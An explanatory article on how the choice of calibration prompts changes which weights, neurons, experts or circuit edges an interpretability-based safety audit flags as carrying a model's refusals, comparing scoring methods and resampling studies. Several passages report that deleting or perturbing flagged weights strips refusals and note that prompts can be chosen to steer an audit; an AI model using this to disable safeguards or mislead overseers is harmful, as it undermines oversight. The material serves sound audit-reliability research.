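# How calibration data affects which model components a safety audit flags

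## From a small prompt set to a list of flagged components

Large language models learn to refuse harmful requests during training. No engineer writes the refusal into a particular part of the network, and nobody can simply read off from the finished model where it sits. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the numbers inside a trained network produce its behaviour, offers tools for finding out, and some safety audits use them. The auditor runs a small set of prompts through the model, computes for each part a number that estimates how much that part contributes to refusing, and flags the parts with the highest numbers. The set of prompts is the calibration set. (The word has another common meaning in machine learning, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which has nothing to do with this one.)

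Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) carried out an analysis of this kind, which later work often revisits, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Their main model was Llama2-7B-chat, a Meta chat model with about seven billion weights. They took 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection of such requests, and built a pool of 7,220 pairs, each a harmful request with a refusal from the model. They sampled 128 pairs from the pool, scored every weight in the model's main matrices on each pair, and averaged each weight's 128 scores. In every row of every matrix, they flagged the weights with the top q per cent of averages, for many values of q. A cut-off of 1% flags 41 weights in a row of 4,096, and roughly 65 million in total. An auditor would report these weights as the model's safety region, the set said to carry its safety behaviour.

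The researchers could have used a different 128 pairs. Another draw from the same collection would have given slightly different averages, and another collection of requests might have given very different ones. Different averages can change which weights are on the list.

### What gets a score

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and adjusting parts of a model, describes their structure. Each word or piece of a word travels up the stack as a long vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector twice. First, a set of attention heads adds information from earlier positions in the text. Then a feed-forward block, which contains thousands of neurons and works on each position separately, adds its own output. The heads and blocks compute with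 matrices of learned numbers, called weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward block has many versions, called experts, and each word passes through only a few of them. Because the heads and blocks all add to one stream, researchers can split the final prediction into contributions from separate parts.

A component is any part that an auditor can score separately: a weight, a neuron, an attention head, an expert, a layer, or an edge (a connection between two parts). A circuit is a flagged set of connected components that is thought to carry out a task.

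Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight, while Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, use it for an entire row or column of a matrix, which holds thousands of weights. Two lists of "safety neurons" may therefore contain quite different kinds of components.

There is also some doubt about whether any of these units is the right one. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers. If a component has several functions, its score will depend on which of them the calibration set activates.

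### From prompts to list

Most audits of this kind follow the same steps, though auditors can carry out each one in different ways. They choose prompts, score each component on each prompt, average the scores, rank the components, apply a cutoff, and report the flagged components.

The calibration sets are small, ranging from 100 to 2,000 examples across the four methods that Li and colleagues compare. They also come from few sources, often AdvBench. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, also sample their harmful prompts from it. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, object to using a public dataset unchanged, because a prompt labelled unsafe may not draw an unsafe answer from the model under study. They first query the model, then sort its answers into safe and unsafe with a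 classifier, group similar answers and keep 32 representative examples of each kind.

Scoring means estimating how much one component matters to the output for one prompt, for instance by how much the output would change without it. Measuring this directly for billions of weights would take far too much computation, so auditors use shortcuts.

Averaging then turns many scores per component into one, though not every method averages. SafeNeuron, one of the four methods in the comparison by Li and colleagues, keeps the neurons that consistently rank near the top across 200 harmful queries. Under a strict version of that rule, one odd prompt can remove a neuron from the list, whereas it would barely change an average over 200 prompts.

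An audit can rank weights across the whole model or within smaller groups. Wei and colleagues rank them within each matrix row, so they flag the same share of weights in every row. The number of flagged weights in each layer therefore doesn't show which layers matter most, because the method fixes that number in advance.

Many audits also need a second list, of components that matter for ordinary tasks. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, the model lost its safety, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. The list evidently included weights that the model needs for almost everything. They therefore ran the same method on harmless prompts to find a "utility region", and subtracted it from the safety region. Subtracting the top 5% for utility from the top 5% for safety left 2.41% of the weights. When they deleted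 those, 92% of plain harmful requests succeeded and accuracy was 0.51. The subtraction more or less works, but it makes the final list depend on two calibration sets.

Before reporting, a careful auditor tests whether the flagged components affect the model's behavior. Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama3-8B-Instruct and then tried harmful requests from a different dataset, HarmBench. The share that succeeded rose from 15.3% to 59.1%, compared with 15.6% when they added noise to a random 1% of the weights. This is good evidence that the flagged weights matter for safety, and testing on a second dataset strengthens it, but it doesn't rule out other lists that would pass the same test.

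### The average the auditor is after

A claim such as "these weights carry the model's refusals" covers far more than 128 requests. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, spell out what follows. Their subject is circuits, but the reasoning carries over to any list built from averages. Write S(e, x) for the score of component e on input x. The quantity of interest is the expected score over the distribution D of all inputs that the claim covers:

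μ(e) = E[S(e, x)], with x drawn from D.

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has all the inputs. The auditor has n of them and takes the mean:

Ŝ(e) = (1/n) · [S(e, x₁) + S(e, x₂) + … + S(e, xₙ)].

(Many circuit methods pair each input with an altered version, called the comparison input, and average over these pairs.) A selection rule then turns the estimated averages into a list of flagged components. This list is therefore an estimate of the one that the true averages would have produced.

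Suppose a component's score varies so much from prompt to prompt that its standard deviation equals its mean. With 128 independent prompts, the standard error of the average score is 1/√128 of the mean, or about 9%. Four times as many prompts would halve it. An error of 9% won't change whether a component is flagged if its average is three times the cut-off. But when the cut-off selects the top 1% of several billion weights, a great many weights have averages within a few per cent of it, and each of those has close to an even chance of being flagged. Méloux and colleagues observe that the selection step can amplify small fluctuations in the scores into large differences in the result.

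That calculation assumes the prompts are independent. The 7,220 pairs in Wei and colleagues' pool come from only 420 instructions, so some pairs share an instruction. If the pairs are spread evenly across instructions, a draw of 128 will contain about 110 different ones. The loss of independent prompts is modest here, but it would be severe for an auditor who generated thousands of paraphrases of twenty requests and counted each as a separate prompt.

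Adding prompts also improves the estimate only for the population they come from. With ten thousand AdvBench-style requests, an auditor could estimate very precisely which weights matter for requests of that style. If the claim also covers Korean prompts, long conversations, or requests that hide their purpose, a larger n won't reduce the error from leaving those out. If the auditor never defines D, it is unclear what the list estimates.

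### What the lists are for

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a new task, and it may then refuse less even if the new data are harmless. One natural remedy is to freeze the flagged weights during fine-tuning, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Wei and colleagues' model complied with 91% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples, and freezing 48% of its weights, chosen by safety score, did not change that figure. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, in its 2026 review of defences, likewise reports that freezing flagged neurons does not generally prevent later attacks.

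Qi and colleagues got a much better result. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct to classify news while protecting the critical weights, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 10.4 when they picked the trainable weights at random. But they trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores and froze the rest, so their experiment gives little evidence on whether freezing only the top 1% would have been enough.

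Another use is in quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, and can damage its safety behaviour. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) rank weights higher for importance to safety and fairness and lower for importance to general ability, then keep the top-ranked share at 16 bits.

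A developer can also look for the components behind unsafe answers and delete them. Si and colleagues removed about 3% of Mistral-7B's parameters this way. Unsafe responses fell from 22.8% to 1.17%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46%.

Finally, auditors can use the list to tell an overseer where a behaviour is located. Qi and colleagues conclude, for example, that many safety-critical weights lie in the middle layers of ordinary models, in a part of the attention mechanism, and in the late-layer experts of mixture-of-experts models. Sharkey and colleagues count monitoring and auditing among the field's main applications. Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable results can give people unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

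This last use, telling an overseer that refusal resides in certain weights, is the most vulnerable to a change of prompts because the list itself is the finding. Someone who deletes weights can test the model that remains, and if it behaves well, it may not matter much that deleting different weights would have worked too.

### How to compare two lists

The usual measure is the overlap, also known as the Jaccard index or intersection over union (IoU). It is the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

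J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two audits of a model with 1,000 components might each flag 10 of them. If 6 components appear on both lists, then 14 appear on at least one, and J = 6/14, or about 0.43.

The two lists share 6 of their 10 entries, which is more than that figure suggests. For lists of equal length, an overlap of J means that they share 2J/(1 + J) of their entries, which is 0.6 here. An overlap of 0.25 means they share 40%, and an overlap of 0.5 means they share two thirds.

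Two lists will also share a few components by chance. If each list is a random selection of a fraction q of all components, a given component lands on both with probability q² and on at least one with probability 2q − q². The expected overlap is therefore close to q²/(2q − q²) = q/(2 − q). This is about 0.005 for a cut-off at the top 1%, 0.026 at 5%, and 0.11 at 20%. An overlap of 0.1 is thus about twenty times the chance level at the 1% cut-off, but no better than chance at 20%.

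Two lists can overlap well above chance just because some weights are large, or sit where activations are large, and so score highly on almost any text. A stronger test is to compare a list with the one that the same method produces from harmless prompts. Wei and colleagues compared their safety and utility lists layer by layer and found less overlap in the feed-forward blocks than in the attention blocks.

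Some published overlap figures cover more than two lists. Li and colleagues divide the number of components that appear on all ten lists by the number that appear on at least one, and find mostly low to moderate values. Adding a list can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged, so the figure is not comparable to a pairwise overlap, and neither the conversion nor the chance level above applies to it.

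### How the data can move the list

A fresh draw of prompts from the same source shifts the averages slightly by chance, which is enough to move components near the cut-off on or off the list. A different dataset of harmful requests brings a different mix of harms, and perhaps a different definition of harmful. The domain of the text may also change, so that the auditor scores components on one subject, language or style and makes a claim about another. Even when the request stays the same, a paraphrase or a new comparison input may change what each score measures. Someone who knows how the scoring works can also choose prompts deliberately to get a component onto the list or keep it off.

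## How the calibration data enters each importance score

Several of the scores that safety auditors use come from pruning, which means deleting some of a model's weights to reduce its size and the compute it needs. Pruning removes the weights with the lowest scores, while an auditor uses the same formulas to find the weights with the highest scores. Most of these formulas contain nothing specific to refusal, so often only the choice of calibration prompts makes the score a measure of safety.

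### Wanda

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, whose name abbreviates "weights and activations". A weight matrix W turns a vector of inputs into a vector of outputs: output i is the sum of W_ij · x_j over all inputs j. Wanda gives each weight the score

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂.

Here |W_ij| is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. X_j is the list of values that input j takes across the calibration set, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its norm, ‖X_j‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the values' squares. The score includes this norm because a small weight can still change the output a lot if its input is large.

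The prompts affect the scores only through the norm, which is the same for all the weights in a column. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but their scores use only 4,096 numbers from the calibration set.

Changing the calibration prompts can change the ranking of weights even though the model stays the same. If two weights in the same row have sizes 0.5 and 0.3, and their inputs have norms of 2 and 3 on one set of prompts, multiplying size by norm gives scores of 1.0 and 0.9, so the first weight ranks higher. On another set the norms are 2 and 4, the scores are 1.0 and 1.2, and the second weight ranks higher. The order flips when the second norm is more than 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, times the first. If the second weight were 0.05, its input's norm would have to be more than ten times the other's. New prompts can therefore easily reorder weights of similar size, but reordering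 weights of very different sizes takes a much larger change in the activations.

The norm is computed over all tokens together, so long texts count for more than short ones. A 200-token answer contributes ten times as many squared values as a 20-token answer. Large values also have a disproportionate effect, since a value twice as large adds four times as much to the sum.

When Wei and colleagues applied Wanda to refusal, they counted only the tokens of the model's response. The harmful request therefore affects the score indirectly, through the information that attention heads carry from it to the response tokens. One version of their dataset keeps only the words that signal the refusal, such as "I am sorry".

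Wanda approximates how much removing a weight changes its layer's output. The formula does not measure whether that change makes the model less likely to refuse.

### SNIP

SNIP does use the model's final output. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) designed it in *SNIP* for pruning image classifiers before training. They imagined a switch c_j on every connection, equal to 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent. Flipping each switch separately would take millions of runs through the data, so they computed how fast the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) changes as the switch starts to move away from 1. One forward and one backward pass give this rate for all the switches. For each connection, the rate equals the weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight (*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, 2022).

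Wei and colleagues adapted the score to refusal. For a request paired with a refusal, their loss is L(x) = −log p(response | prompt), which is low when the model finds the refusal likely. The score is

I(W_ij) = average over x of |W_ij · ∂L(x)/∂W_ij|.

The product inside the bars is a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. It is accurate only if the loss doesn't curve much between the weight's current value and zero.

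A SNIP score depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging over examples. Lee and colleagues averaged the gradient over a batch of 100 or 128 images and then took the absolute value, whereas Wei and colleagues took the absolute value for each example and then averaged. If the product of a weight and its gradient is +0.4 on one example and −0.4 on another, the first method gives a score of 0 and the second gives 0.4. An auditor who writes only "we used SNIP" hasn't told the reader which method produced the list of flagged components.

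For one example, the gradient expands into a sum over tokens:

∂L/∂W_ij = Σ_t g_it · x_jt,

where x_jt is the value of input j at token t, and g_it is the rate at which the loss changes when output i rises slightly at that token. The inputs x_jt also appear in Wanda. The terms g_it are new. They depend on the refusal text and on everything the later layers do with the output.

Gradient-based scores also depend on the probability p that the model already assigns to the response. The gradient of −log p shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so a request that the model refuses with near certainty adds very little to the average. Borderline requests should therefore have an outsized influence on the list of flagged components, and a sample of 128 might contain only a few of them.

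### Why Wanda's lists should agree more

Both scores multiply the weight's size, which is the same for every dataset, by a factor that depends on the data. In Wanda, that factor is an activation norm shared by all the weights in a column. In SNIP, it is a gradient that differs from weight to weight, can cancel across tokens, and varies with the request, the response and the model's confidence. Two datasets will therefore probably produce more similar lists under Wanda than under SNIP.

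Magnitude pruning, an older method, scores each weight by |W_ij| alone, so its lists would be the same for every calibration set, harmful or harmless, and would contain no information about refusal. Wanda falls between magnitude pruning and a score that depends entirely on the data.

Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that found a few values inside large models are about 100 times larger than typical ones. This probably adds to the effect, because if the same few inputs are this large on most text, the weights attached to them will score highly whatever the prompts are about.

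Li and colleagues found more overlap for Wanda than for SNIP in all four models where they ran both. This fits the inference, but without a comparison against lists from harmless prompts, it is weak evidence that Wanda locates safety better. The inference also does not apply to every score with a similar name. *Wanda++* (2025) describes later scores that add a gradient to Wanda's formula, which makes them depend more on the data.

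### SparseGPT

Wanda treats each input separately. Inputs often rise and fall together, though, and then the model can lose one weight cheaply because another can take over its work. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, take this into account. For a weight w_j in one row of a matrix, their score is

ε_j = w_j² / [H⁻¹]_jj, with H = XXᵀ.

X is the table of input values, with a row for each input and a column for each token. Each entry of H is the sum, over all tokens, of the product of two inputs' values. H is the Hessian of the layer's squared output error, up to a constant, so it describes the curvature of the error as the weights change. [H⁻¹]_jj is the j-th diagonal entry of the inverse of H. The score ε_j is the smallest error possible after deleting w_j and adjusting the other weights in the row.

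For SparseGPT's score, the calibration set supplies a matrix of relations between inputs. Consider a row with two inputs, each with norm 1, whose values have cosine similarity ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are proportional. The score is then w_j²(1 − ρ²), which is 0.75w_j² when ρ = 0.5 and 0.19w_j² when ρ = 0.9. A new set of prompts could therefore cut the score to about a quarter without changing either norm, and Wanda's scores would stay the same. When ρ = 0, the score is the square of Wanda's. Sun and colleagues show that this holds in general if we ignore the relations between different inputs and the small stabilising term λ that implementations add to the diagonal of H.

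The prompts enter a second time when the method deletes weights. After each deletion it changes the surviving weights by

δ = −(w_j / [H⁻¹]_jj) · H⁻¹_:,j,

where H⁻¹_:,j is column j of the inverse. In the two-input example, the survivor grows by ρ times the deleted weight. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.5 and ρ is 0.9, deleting the first raises the second to 0.77. SparseGPT chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns, updates the remaining weights, and scores the next block on the updated values. After the first block, even the weight's size is no longer free of the data. One would expect SparseGPT's lists to vary more between datasets than Wanda's.

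The update also complicates an audit that deletes the flagged weights to see whether refusals disappear. If the auditor deletes them with SparseGPT, the remaining weights change too, so the auditor can't attribute the new behaviour to the deleted weights alone.

Frantar and Alistarh found that, for stable results, the number of calibration samples should be a small multiple of the number of inputs. An auditor who kept only ten-token refusals from 128 pairs would have 1,280 tokens for a layer with 4,096 inputs, so H would have no inverse until the auditor added λ. The choice of λ will affect the scores.

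### Neuron knock-out

The direct way to measure a component's importance is to switch it off. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, do this for neurons, in the sense of whole rows or columns. Theirs is the method that Li and colleagues call SafeNeuron. The importance of a neuron N in layer i for a query x is

‖h_{\N,i}(x) − h_i(x)‖₂,

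where h_i(x) is the vector that the model has computed after layer i, and h_{\N,i}(x) is the same vector with the neuron set to zero. To save time, the researchers compute this for many neurons in parallel, with an approximation in the attention blocks.

Each neuron gets one score per calibration query and is listed only if that score reaches a threshold ε on every query, so adding queries can only shorten the list. With 200 queries, a neuron that passes each one with probability 0.99, independently, has only a 13% chance of passing them all. At 0.999, the chance is 82%. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers' released code replaces the threshold with a rank, requiring a neuron to be among the top 1,000 or 2,000 in its matrix on each query. A neuron can then drop off the list because others scored higher, even if its own effect hasn't changed.

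This formula doesn't refer to safety either. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) uses almost the same formula to find "language-specific" neurons, by keeping those that matter for every document in a language. The neurons get their label from the texts used to find them, so a list made from English harmful queries could include neurons that the model needs for any English query.

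Zhao and colleagues have evidence against the worst case, in which the flagged neurons are mainly neurons for reading English. Switching off the flagged neurons in Llama2-7B-Chat, about 0.5% of the total, raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 4.2% to 87.2%, while switching off as many random neurons raised it to only 6.0%. Average accuracy on two general tests fell only from 36.5% to 34.8% with the flagged neurons off, and it should have collapsed if most of them were for reading English.

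### Expert routing frequency

In a mixture-of-experts model, an auditor can simply count how often the model uses each expert. *SAFEX* (2025) estimates the frequency of expert e in layer l as

p(e | X) = [Σ_i Σ_t 1(e_l,t⁽ⁱ⁾ = e)] / Σ_i T_i.

X is the prompt set, T_i is the number of tokens for prompt i, and e_l,t⁽ⁱ⁾ is the expert that the model uses in layer l at token t. The indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of all tokens that pass through the expert.

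This score consists entirely of token counts from the calibration set, so long responses affect it more than short ones. Suppose the model refuses one request in 20 tokens and answers another in 380. An expert that handles every token of the refusal and none of the answer has a frequency of 0.05. If the auditor computed a frequency for each prompt and averaged the two, it would be 0.5. Refusals tend to be short, so pooling tokens across prompts can hide an expert that is used mainly for refusals.

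The model may also send many tokens to an expert whose output hardly matters, so *SAFEX* tests its selected experts by disabling them. In a Qwen3 model with 6,144 experts, disabling 12 of them lowered the refusal rate by 22%.

### Activation patching, EAP and EAP-IG

Circuit studies usually score edges, the connections between components. Activation patching replaces what an edge carries on one prompt with what it carries on another, then measures how the output changes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the effect of an edge E as

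|L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) − L(x_clean)|.

L measures the model's output, such as its preference for one word over another. x_clean is the original prompt, e_corr is the value the edge takes on the comparison input, and "do" means the researcher directly sets the edge to that value. In one common task, the original prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the comparison input is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is".

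Every score depends on a pair of inputs. An edge that carries the same value for both has no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily to read the sentence. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the score as a random quantity that depends on the pair, rather than as a fixed property of the edge.

Exact patching needs a separate run for each edge and each pair. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, already has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 pairs would take more than 32 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects for a pair from two forward passes and one backward pass. In the notation of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the score of an edge from component u to component v is

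(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L(s).

z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the original prompt s and the comparison input s′. ∇_v L(s) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v, computed on the original prompt. The product (ᵀ marks a transposed vector) is a straight-line estimate of the change in loss.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) can estimate the effects of exact patching poorly. On one task in a small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two (R² = 0.27). Averaging over more prompts does not remove this error, because it comes from the approximation rather than the sample. Even so, EAP was better overall than an earlier automated method based on exact patching at recovering circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand.

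One cause of error is a gradient near zero. The loss may be flat around the original prompt and steep a little further towards the comparison input, and EAP then gives an important edge almost no score. Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, to correct this by averaging the gradient over m blends of the two inputs:

(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), for k = 1, …, m.

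In this formula s and s′ stand for the vectors that represent the words at the model's input, because one can't blend the words themselves. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. The comparison input now enters twice, through the difference in outputs and through the points at which the gradient is taken, whereas in EAP it enters only through the difference. (CEAP, a later variant by Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weights the gradient at each step by how far the edge's value moves during that step.)

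As with SNIP, researchers differ on whether to drop the sign before or after averaging. Syed and colleagues take absolute values and then average over pairs, while Wu and colleagues average the signed scores and keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero. An edge that promotes refusal on half the prompts and opposes it on the other half would rank high under the first method and near the bottom under the second.

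### The second calibration set

The utility region that many audits subtract comes from a calibration set of its own. Wei and colleagues write the result of the subtraction as

S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p).

Sˢ(q) contains the weights that score in the top q% of their row on harmful requests paired with refusals, and Sᵘ(p) contains those that score in the top p% on harmless instructions paired with answers. Subtracting Sᵘ(p) from Sˢ(q) removes the weights that are in both sets. The harmless examples come from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public collection of instructions, with those containing sensitive phrases filtered out.

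After the subtraction, an audit flags a weight only if it is on the safety list and not on the utility list, so sampling error at either list's cut-off can change the result. Suppose that over repeated draws of calibration data, a weight makes the safety list 90% of the time and the utility list 20% of the time. If the safety and utility draws are independent, the weight is flagged with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The chance that two independent audits both flag it is then 52%, compared with 81% if they used the safety list alone.

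Subtracting even a utility list with no sampling error would tend to lower the overlap, because the weights that score highly on all text are the ones most likely to appear in both safety lists. For example, two safety lists of 100 weights that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. If the utility list contains 40 of the shared weights and 10 of the 40 unique to each list, subtracting it leaves 50 weights in each list, 20 of them shared, and the overlap falls to 20/80, or 0.25. Li and colleagues subtracted the same utility region from the safety regions of all ten of their datasets, so their overlap figures include this effect but not the error from redrawing the harmless prompts. Auditors who each chose their own harmless set would probably agree less than those figures suggest.

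Other methods subtract scores instead of lists. *SEAL* (2026) computes, for each neuron j, the difference

Δa_j = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts),

and flags neurons for which the size of this difference is more than two standard deviations above the average size in the same module. If the two samples are independent, their errors add: the variance of the difference is σ_h²/n_h + σ_b²/n_b, where σ² is the variance across prompts, n is the number of prompts, and h and b stand for harmful and benign. A neuron with mean activations of 1.0 and 0.9, each with a standard error of 0.05, has a difference of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.07. Each mean is precise to about 5%, but the difference between them is barely distinguishable from zero. Matching each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject would help, since part of the error would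 then cancel. And because *SEAL* uses the size of the difference, its flagged set can also include neurons that are more active on harmless prompts.

The second set also determines what the remaining components have in common. If the harmful prompts concern weapons and fraud while the harmless ones ask for recipes and summaries, a component that responds to the subject of crime will remain after the subtraction even if it has nothing to do with refusing. *SAFEX* uses disguised versions of the same harmful requests as its second set, and labels an expert as controlling refusals if that expert is among the most frequently selected on the plain requests but not on the disguised ones. Subtracting the experts most frequently selected on harmless prompts instead would leave a different group, even with the same first calibration set and scoring formula.

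## Redrawing the prompts from the same source

When an auditor draws a second set of prompts from the same pool, chance alone will usually change the list of flagged components. Researchers call this resampling variance. Its size depends on how much the scores vary from prompt to prompt, how many prompts the auditor uses, and how many components score close to the cut-off.

### How chance reorders components

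Suppose that, over all the inputs the claim covers, one component's average score is higher than another's by an amount d. On a single prompt the difference may be larger, smaller or negative. Let s be the standard deviation of this difference from prompt to prompt. Over n independent prompts, the average difference has a standard deviation of s/√n, and its distribution is usually close to a bell curve. The sample ranks the two components wrongly when the average difference falls below zero, which happens with a probability of about

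Φ(−d√n / s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If s = 1 and d = 0.1, the probability of a wrong ranking is about 13% with 128 prompts and almost zero with 2,000. If d is 0.02 instead, the probability is about 41% with 128 prompts and still 19% with 2,000. The number of prompts needed grows with the square of s/d, so reducing the probability to 5% takes about 270 prompts when d = 0.1 and about 6,800 when d = 0.02.

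Two auditors who draw their prompts separately disagree about the order whenever exactly one of them is wrong. With 128 prompts each, they disagree 22% of the time for d = 0.1 and 48% of the time for d = 0.02, which is close to the 50% expected if each chose the order at random.

s describes the difference between the two scores, not either score alone. If an unusual prompt raises both scores equally, the difference stays the same. An auditor should therefore score all components on the same prompts, so that these shared fluctuations cancel. The formula holds only if the average follows a bell curve, and it can be far off if a handful of prompts supply most of the total.

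Components near the cut-off have many rivals only a tiny d away, which is why errors gather there.

A rough calculation shows how much redrawing the prompts can change the list of flagged components. Suppose the components' true averages follow a bell curve centred on zero and the audit flags the top 1%. Suppose also that each component's score has a standard deviation across prompts equal to the cut-off value, and that errors are independent between components. The lists from two draws of 128 prompts would then share about 70% of their entries, an overlap of 0.54. With 2,000 prompts per draw, they would share about 92%, an overlap of 0.85. The lists would be more stable if a few components scored far above all the others.

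### How much an effect varies between prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small varies between prompts on two simple language tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt is a text such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" and the correct next word is "Anna". In Greater-Than, the prompt is a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1342 to the year 13" and the correct continuation is a number above 42. The researchers computed the exact effect for every edge and every prompt, which is slower than computing the scores that approximate it.

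They report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the size of the mean. It was often close to 0.5 for exact effects and often above 1 for EAP, the fast approximation. EAP's scores had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor.

The number of prompts needed for a given relative precision grows with the square of this coefficient. An auditor using EAP would therefore need at least four times as many prompts as one using exact patching.

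Méloux and colleagues conclude that the noise makes identifying a stable circuit from a finite sample precarious. That may be too pessimistic for large samples. With a coefficient of variation of 1, the standard error is about 9% of the mean for 128 prompts but only 3% for 1,000. Whether that is precise enough depends on how many edges score close to the cut-off, which the coefficient does not measure.

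### One hundred resampled datasets

The same researchers then tested how much the circuits themselves change. They added two models from Meta with about one billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and a third task, subject-verb agreement. They used the bootstrap, drawing prompts at random with replacement from the original dataset to make 100 new datasets, and ran EAP-IG on each. The average overlap between pairs of circuits, over all models and tasks, was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges.

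The average hides large differences between tasks and models:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Greater-Than | not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small means very little because its circuit for subject-verb agreement was a single edge under almost every setting the researchers tried, and a list with one dominant entry is easy to reproduce. Without this score, the table's average falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

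Méloux and colleagues observe that stability is notably worse in the larger models. Only IOI allows a useful comparison, since Greater-Than has no figure for GPT-2 small. The gap on IOI is wide, but the circuits also differ in quality. On the original data, EAP-IG's usual settings gave a circuit of 20 edges in GPT-2 small, which disagreed with the full model on 11% of prompts. In each Llama model, the circuit had only seven edges and disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts. When lists are this short, a few differing edges lower the overlap a lot. For example, two lists of seven edges that share four have an overlap of 4/10. The experiment therefore shows that EAP-IG did badly on this task in two closely related models, but it is weak evidence that lists become less stable as models grow.

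Across all models and tasks, the circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average. The circuits from the original data were just as bad. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on IOI, the error was 69% both with and without resampling. Resampling therefore cannot be the cause of the errors, although the researchers take the 44% average as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data.

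The researchers also generated fresh datasets for the same tasks, which is closer to what a second auditor would do. The average overlap was then 0.790, much higher than under the bootstrap. (Paraphrased prompts gave a similar figure.)

For a plain average, the bootstrap's repeated prompts would explain little of the difference, because two bootstrap samples differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. Two effects almost exactly cancel. When a bootstrap sample is as large as the original dataset, each prompt has a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, of being left out, so the sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts and is less informative. But any two bootstrap samples share about 40% of the original prompts, which makes them more alike.

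On IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits from fresh datasets had an error of 15%, compared with 66% under the bootstrap. Repeated prompts can't explain a gap that large, so the datasets probably differed in some other way too. Méloux and colleagues do not state how many prompts the original datasets contained, so it is hard to apply either 0.561 or 0.790 to an audit with 128 prompts.

### A less noisy score

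Some of the variation between prompts comes from the scoring method, and a better method could remove it. This is the idea behind CEAP, which Wu and colleagues proposed partly in reply to the bootstrap results.

Both EAP-IG and CEAP move the input from the comparison input to the original prompt in K small steps. Let a_k be the value that an edge carries after k steps, and let g_k be the gradient of the model's output measure with respect to that value. (An edge carries many numbers, and both methods add up the scores for all of them.) EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the value, a_K − a_0, by the average gradient. CEAP computes

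Σ_k g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k), for k = 0, …, K − 1.

EAP-IG's plain average would be right if the edge's value changed steadily along the path, but in a real network the value may barely change for most of the path and then jump.

Wu and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which two edges, A and B, each add to the output along a path with three equal stretches. The value on edge A rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3. These increases raise the output by the same amount in the first and last stretches but have no effect in the middle one, so A's true contribution is 2/3. The value on edge B rises by 1 in each stretch and raises the output by a third as much each time, so B's true contribution is 1.

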